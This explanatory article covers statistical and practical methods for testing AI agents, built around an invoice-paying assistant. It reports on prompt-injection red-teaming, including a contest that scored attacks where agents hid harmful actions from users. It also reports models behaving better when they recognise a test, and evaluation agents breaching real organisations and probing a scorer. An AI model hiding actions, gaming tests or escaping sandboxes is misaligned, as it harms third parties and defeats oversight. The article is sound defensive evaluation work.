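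So many runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for an agent whose runs cost $5 to $15 each. Checking the interval after every run and stopping once the answer looks clear can reduce the number of runs, but it makes errors more likely because each check is another chance for a lucky streak to lead to the wrong conclusion.

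AgentAssay therefore uses a method designed for repeated checking, Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with at most a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. After each run, the tester adds a number to a running total. The number is the logarithm of how likely the result would be at 80% divided by how likely it would be at 90%:

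- A success adds ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.118.
- A failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.693.

The agent passes if the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95), about −2.25, and fails if it rises to ln(0.90/0.05), about 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. In a mixed record, each failure cancels out about six successes. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, while a test of fixed size would need about 100. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives averages of 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from the paper's own formula.)

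Testing for rare harms still takes many runs. With the same error rates, an agent needs at least 249 runs to pass a test that distinguishes a 0.1% failure rate from a 1% rate, even if none of the runs fails.

Testing more scenarios also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 50 independent scenarios has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 92%. AgentAssay corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence. With 50 scenarios, the one with the clearest sign of a regression counts only if a result that extreme would have at most a 0.1% chance of occurring when there is no regression.

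### How much AgentAssay's experiments show

Bhardwaj compared these methods on ten combinations of model and task. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, 78% fewer than the 100 used by the fixed-size test. But every agent passed every run, and the sequential test reaches a pass fastest when no run fails. The 78% reduction is therefore the best case, and an agent that sometimes fails would need more runs.

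AgentAssay can also compare versions of an agent by their behaviour. It turns each trace into a list of numbers, called a behavioural fingerprint, that includes how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and whether it encountered errors. It then tests whether the fingerprints of two versions differ. This could reveal a change that pass rates don't show, such as an assistant that still makes the right payment but now opens every email first.

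In the paper's table, fingerprints have a detection power of 86% and pass-or-fail tests have a power of zero, although the text also gives 79% for fingerprints. These figures don't show how well fingerprints find regressions. The pass rate never fell, so the pass-or-fail tests had no regression to detect. Bhardwaj counted differences in behaviour as detections, without showing that they made any agent worse. Experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation.

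The claim of a 100% saving also needs caution, because it comes from analysing recorded traces instead of running the agent again. Recorded traces are useful for measuring coverage or checking an old version against a new rule, but they can't show how a new version behaves. The paper notes that a regression test needs new runs of that version.

### Estimating how much behaviour remains unseen

The number of possible tool sequences is unlimited, because an agent can always make another call. A tester who has seen 30 different sequences therefore can't say what share of all sequences that is. It is easier to estimate how likely the next run is to produce a new sequence. Fuzzing researchers do this with the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

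Suppose 200 runs of the invoice assistant produced 30 different sequences, 14 of which occurred only once. The estimate is the number of sequences seen once divided by the number of runs:

14 / 200 = 7%

This works because a run's sequence is absent from the other 199 runs only if it occurred once in the whole set of 200. That is true of 14 runs, so about 7% of runs at this stage produce a new sequence. If the tester continues until only two sequences have occurred exactly once in 1,000 runs, the estimate falls to 0.2%, and further testing of the same kind is unlikely to find much more.

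AgentAssay uses a related formula, Chao1, to estimate the total number of sequences. Ecologists developed it to estimate how many species live in an area from the ones they have caught. If *d* is the number of different sequences seen, *f*₁ the number seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice, the estimated total is

*d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If seven of the 30 sequences occurred exactly twice, the estimated total is 30 + 14²/14 = 44, and the tests have covered about 68% of it. One more new sequence would raise the estimate to about 47 and lower the coverage to 66%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this measure can temporarily fall when testing finds something new, so a falling number doesn't necessarily mean the tests have become worse.

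Both estimates assume that every run is an independent draw from the same source of inputs. A fuzzer that adapts its inputs breaks this assumption. Suppose that on run 190 it finds an email that leads the assistant to start forwarding letters. It spends the last ten runs altering that email, and each version produces a new sequence. The next run will probably produce another new sequence, so the true probability of seeing one is far above 7%. Alternatively, if the fuzzer keeps returning to an email that always produces the same sequence, it may rarely find anything new, even though other emails could produce many unseen sequences.

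To get a usable estimate, the tester can stop the fuzzer, keep its collection of seeds fixed, and generate a fresh random set of inputs from those seeds using the same rules for altering them. The estimate applies to inputs generated this way. It gives the probability of new behaviour, not of harmful behaviour, so the tester still needs an oracle to judge any new sequence.

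## Whether test results hold in deployment

A Good–Turing estimate holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Once the company deploys the invoice assistant, the assistant receives emails from real suppliers and fraudsters, and `pay_invoice` connects to a real bank. The model may also behave differently when nothing suggests it is being tested. Any of these differences can make a test result misleading.

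### Four kinds of test environment

The easiest way to build a test environment is to have a second language model imitate the tools. ToolEmu, a 2023 benchmark, did this so that researchers could test agents with dangerous tools without building the tools first. When the assistant calls `get_supplier`, the second model makes up a plausible record based on the tool's description. This can expose decision faults, because the assistant still chooses its own actions. But no tool code runs, so the SQL flaw in `get_supplier` can't appear. The second model may also give inconsistent answers, such as one account number on the first lookup and another on the second. If the assistant then pays the wrong account, the fault may lie in the imitation.

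A programmed simulation such as AgentDojo avoids such contradictions, but it contains only what its programmers put in, and it can have bugs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's default scenarios, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

CAISI also used an isolated copy of a real system. It gave the agent command-line access to a Linux container that represented the user's computer, then tested whether an attacker could make the agent download and run a program. The commands actually ran, so the testers could observe their effects.

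In a live system, the agent works with the real tools and guards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest with prizes in which participants attack agent harnesses already in production. However, a company can't safely let strangers provoke every kind of harm this way, because some harms are irreversible.

| Environment | Failures it can show | Failures it may invent | Failures it may hide |
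|---|---|---|---|
| Tools imitated by a language model | Bad choices, even with tools that don't exist yet | Mistakes caused by made-up or contradictory results | Code faults in the tools |
| Programmed simulation | Bad choices in a world that behaves the same way each time | Mistakes caused by bugs or missing functions | Anything the programmers left out |
| Isolated copy | Code faults and the effects of commands | Errors caused by missing outside services | How real services and people would react |
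| Live system | Failures under real conditions | Few, apart from disruption caused by the test | Harms that are rare or too dangerous to provoke |

A simulation can be easier than deployment in some ways and harder in others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing how well models can hack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model solved the test in all 12 attempts, although AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to do so. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, the network had no cloud services, real users or security staff, so the test couldn't show whether the model would have escaped notice. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was probably better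 protected than many real ones. AISI also tested the model without the public version's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result is better evidence of the model's abilities than of what customers could do with the product.

### Why a fixed set of attacks ages

In January 2025, CAISI published a test of an agent running Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to injection at the time. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and specialists from the UK institute then developed new attacks against this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment. On the remaining tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The agent was the same in both tests, so the 11% rate was mainly due to the old attacks being weak.

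The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker might not need detailed knowledge of the agent's surroundings. CAISI added injection tasks to the benchmark, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. Across five injection tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The average gave equal weight to an innocuous email and to an attack that stole the user's files, deleted them and demanded a ransom, so CAISI also recommends reporting each task separately.

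An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and changes the attack to beat it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against such attackers. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a chatbot. The researchers chose from four methods of attack:

- using the model's gradients to select changes to the text
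- training a language model to write attacks by rewarding its successes
- having a language model mutate promising attacks, much as a fuzzer does
- holding a competition with more than 500 human participants

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Two of the defences, repeating the user's request and marking which text to trust, closely resemble ones from the VeriGrey experiments. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's standard attacks, but their adaptive search exceeded 95% against both defences. VeriGrey's fuzzer had completed about two thirds of injection tasks against its versions of these defences, though with different models and measures.

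Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much it would cost. A defence that fails such a test may still stop a fraudster who sends the same email to thousands of companies, but it is a poor choice as the only protection for a payment.

An attacker can adapt even within a single conversation. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent over several rounds and sees each reply before trying again. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, so a test that stopped there would have made the agents look almost perfectly secure.

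Fixed attacks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. On a saturated test, nearly every model scores near the maximum, so the test can't show which is better. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that the old tests no longer reveal.

### A public competition and its counting rules

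Competitions are another way to keep attacks current. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American institutes. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used ordinary tools, whose results were either generated by a language model or prepared in advance. In 15 it worked on code, often in copies of real open-source projects, and in eight it operated simple web pages through a graphical interface.

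Participants wrote the hostile text for one fixed place in each scenario, such as an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. This rule suits attacks that are meant to go unnoticed, but it excludes runs in which the agent took the harmful action and mentioned it, so the rate of harmful actions was probably higher than the reported success rate.

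Every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both older models now. The choice of denominator matters a great deal here, because participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging:

| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
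| Every conversation with an agent | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| Every attack submitted for judging | 67,634 | 8,648 | 12.8% |

The published rates use the first method. Neither method is wrong, but a reader who compared one test's 3.2% with another test's 12.8% could mistake a difference in counting method for a difference in security.

Dziemian and colleagues go too far in describing their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. The participants had more information than most real attackers, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke. But the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end, so the participants hadn't run out of ideas, and a more skilled group might have had a higher success rate.

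CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in later tests, attacks that had worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. This fits the AgentVigil results, in which templates developed on o3-mini did poorly against a more resistant Claude model. Testers who want reusable attacks should therefore develop them against the most resistant model available. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

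### The newest results from developers

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Schneier on Security, also gives single-attempt results for Gray Swan's test: 0.2% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5%, nearly three times that for Opus 5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers, but warns that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

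*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. These scores correspond to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%, so the model failed nearly 300 times as often against indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. An agent that reads other people's emails is exposed mainly to indirect injection, so the indirect score is more relevant to its owner.

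These figures can't be used to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's, because the tests used different attacks and scoring rules. Even one model's figures depend on the safeguards around it. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### When a model recognises a test

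A model may behave differently if something in its prompt suggests it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The invoice assistant might get this hint from an inbox with only four emails, a supplier called "Test Printing Ltd" or a bank that confirms every payment instantly.

The effect on results can be large. Suppose the assistant would pay a fraudster in 5% of runs, but never does so when it recognises a test:

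| Share of test runs that the assistant recognises | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 2% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5% |

If a new version recognised 90% of the tests instead of 60%, its measured failure rate would fall by three quarters with no improvement in deployment. More runs would make the measured rate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to the failure rate in deployment.

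Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported evidence of such an effect in September 2025. They found that models often mentioned a possible test in their written reasoning, and took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they didn't.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models did about equally well on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. He argues that equal scores are a bad sign, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. His argument is plausible but hard to confirm, because a model can recognise a test and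 still behave as it would anywhere else. More frequent remarks about testing also don't show how much the behaviour changed.

The remarks are also an incomplete measure, because a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra did this. Searching traces for words such as "test" or "simulation" therefore finds only some of the affected runs. A tester also can't simply discard the runs the search finds, because the remaining runs may differ in other ways, such as being easier.

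The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary work. Dziemian and colleagues started their coding scenarios from conversations based on real transcripts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex. For the invoice assistant, the tester could copy a month of the company's real inbox, remove private details and add one fraudulent email. Realistic traffic gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested, but it may contain very few opportunities for serious harm. The tester still has to add some, and the added emails may reveal the test. According to its *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research has asked the US standards agency, NIST, to support the development of better methods.

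### Tests that reached real systems

Realistic tests need working tools, which agents can also use to affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports on the incident in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the evaluation should have kept them apart. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

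Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. UNIAN reports that agents have increasingly left test environments in recent months and attacked real systems, including US government websites and the systems of Australia's health ministry.

These failures of test isolation harmed people who had no part in the tests, and they also make the test results harder to interpret. If the agents can exchange messages, their runs are no longer independent, so the usual formula for bounding the failure rate doesn't apply. If an agent can learn how the scorer works, a high score may reflect that knowledge instead of good performance on the task.

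OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Infobae reports that by November it had improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A pause prevents further accidents only while it lasts, so the improved isolation matters more in the long run. A system like Control Room is a useful second barrier, but it has to detect a problem before the agent does damage.

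The invoice assistant's tester can apply the same principle on a small scale. The test copy should have bank credentials that the real bank rejects, a mail server that can't deliver anything outside the test, and a separate inbox for each run. Before running the model in the copy, the tester should use an ordinary script to try to reach the real bank from inside it. Telling the assistant not to contact outside systems doesn't isolate it, because the model being tested might not follow the instruction.

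### What an audit record should contain

A test result is useful to an insurer, a customer or a new employee only if they can tell what the tester tested. The record for the invoice assistant might look like this:

| Item | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and date | The provider updates the model and nobody notices |
| Harness | Code version, prompts and language | Readers blame the model for an effect of the prompt |
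| Tools | Versions, descriptions and which ones were imitations | A mock `pay_invoice` passes for the real one |
| Permissions and guards | Accounts, limits, and which guards were switched on | A result with a payment cap seems to apply without one |
| Attack budget | What the attackers knew, their methods, attempts and computing power | A weak attack looks like a strong defence |
| Runs | Number of runs and different inputs, and any that the tester excluded | Repeats of 20 emails look like 1,000 independent tests |
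| Oracle | Rules or judge model, with known error rates | Readers can't tell what counted as harm |
| Traces | Complete records of calls and results | Nobody can check the verdicts |

Details of the harness can affect results in unexpected ways that a record of only the model and the success rate would miss. When Chen changed the language spoken by the simulated customers in τ-bench, the overall success rate showed no clear difference, but the rate at which one agent's runs broke down changed by a factor of two to ten. In a second set of tasks, the effect was reversed.

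Traces let a reader check how much of a score has evidence behind it. Chen describes an audit method by Gao and Zhou that sorts runs into those whose records support a pass, those whose records show a failure and those whose records are insufficient. If *P* is the number of supported passes, *U* the number of unclear runs and *N* the total, the true success rate lies between

*P* / *N* and (*P* + *U*) / *N*

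For example, if the records of 500 runs support 470 passes and 10 failures and leave 20 unclear, the success rate is between 94% and 98%. This range comes from missing evidence and is separate from a confidence interval, which allows for chance. Gao and Zhou audited 300 runs of a later version of τ-bench and found 24 in which the score did not match the recorded actions.

Chen also argues that researchers should keep the original records, not just the instructions for producing them, because anyone who follows the instructions months later will test a different system. Huo and colleagues advise companies to keep traces at least until the agent's rollout is complete, indexed by task, date and outcome. The invoice assistant's traces contain account numbers and private letters, so the company would need to restrict access to the traces or remove those details before storing them.

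A record can also be useful without including working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment but only a small set of successful attacks, all of which had worked on an open model and none on the closed ones. They gave the complete data to the British and American institutes and gave each developer the attacks on its own models.

### When to test again

A change to any item in the record can make an old result invalid, but not every change requires repeating every test:

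| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Ordinary requests, fault injection and a fresh search for attacks |
| New prompt or tool description | Saved requests and attacks, and a short new search |
| New harness or tool code | Static analysis and fuzzing of the changed code, then a sample of complete runs |
| New tool, skill or server | Every chain that leads into or out of it |
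| Wider permissions or a weaker guard | All tests of the affected sinks |
| New kind of user or document | Ordinary requests and attacks from the new source |
| New oracle | Scoring of the saved traces, with no new runs if they contain enough detail |

Warnings in tool descriptions stopped most attacks in the MCP experiment by Shi and colleagues, so removing a warning could be as serious as removing a guard. Changes to tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like changes to documentation. Fixing a bug in a simulation can also change the results, so the tester should run the old and new agents in the same version of the simulation.

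Some tests need repeating even if the agent has not changed, because attackers get better models and learn from each other. The company could run a new search every few months and whenever someone publishes a successful attack on a similar agent.

Huo and colleagues recommend a full rehearsal before deployment in a copy that closely matches the production system, and automatic alerts after deployment for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failures. They also suggest linking each user complaint to the trace of the run. If a clerk reports a wrong payment, the tester can restore that run in the isolated copy, find the cause and add the email to the next round of tests.
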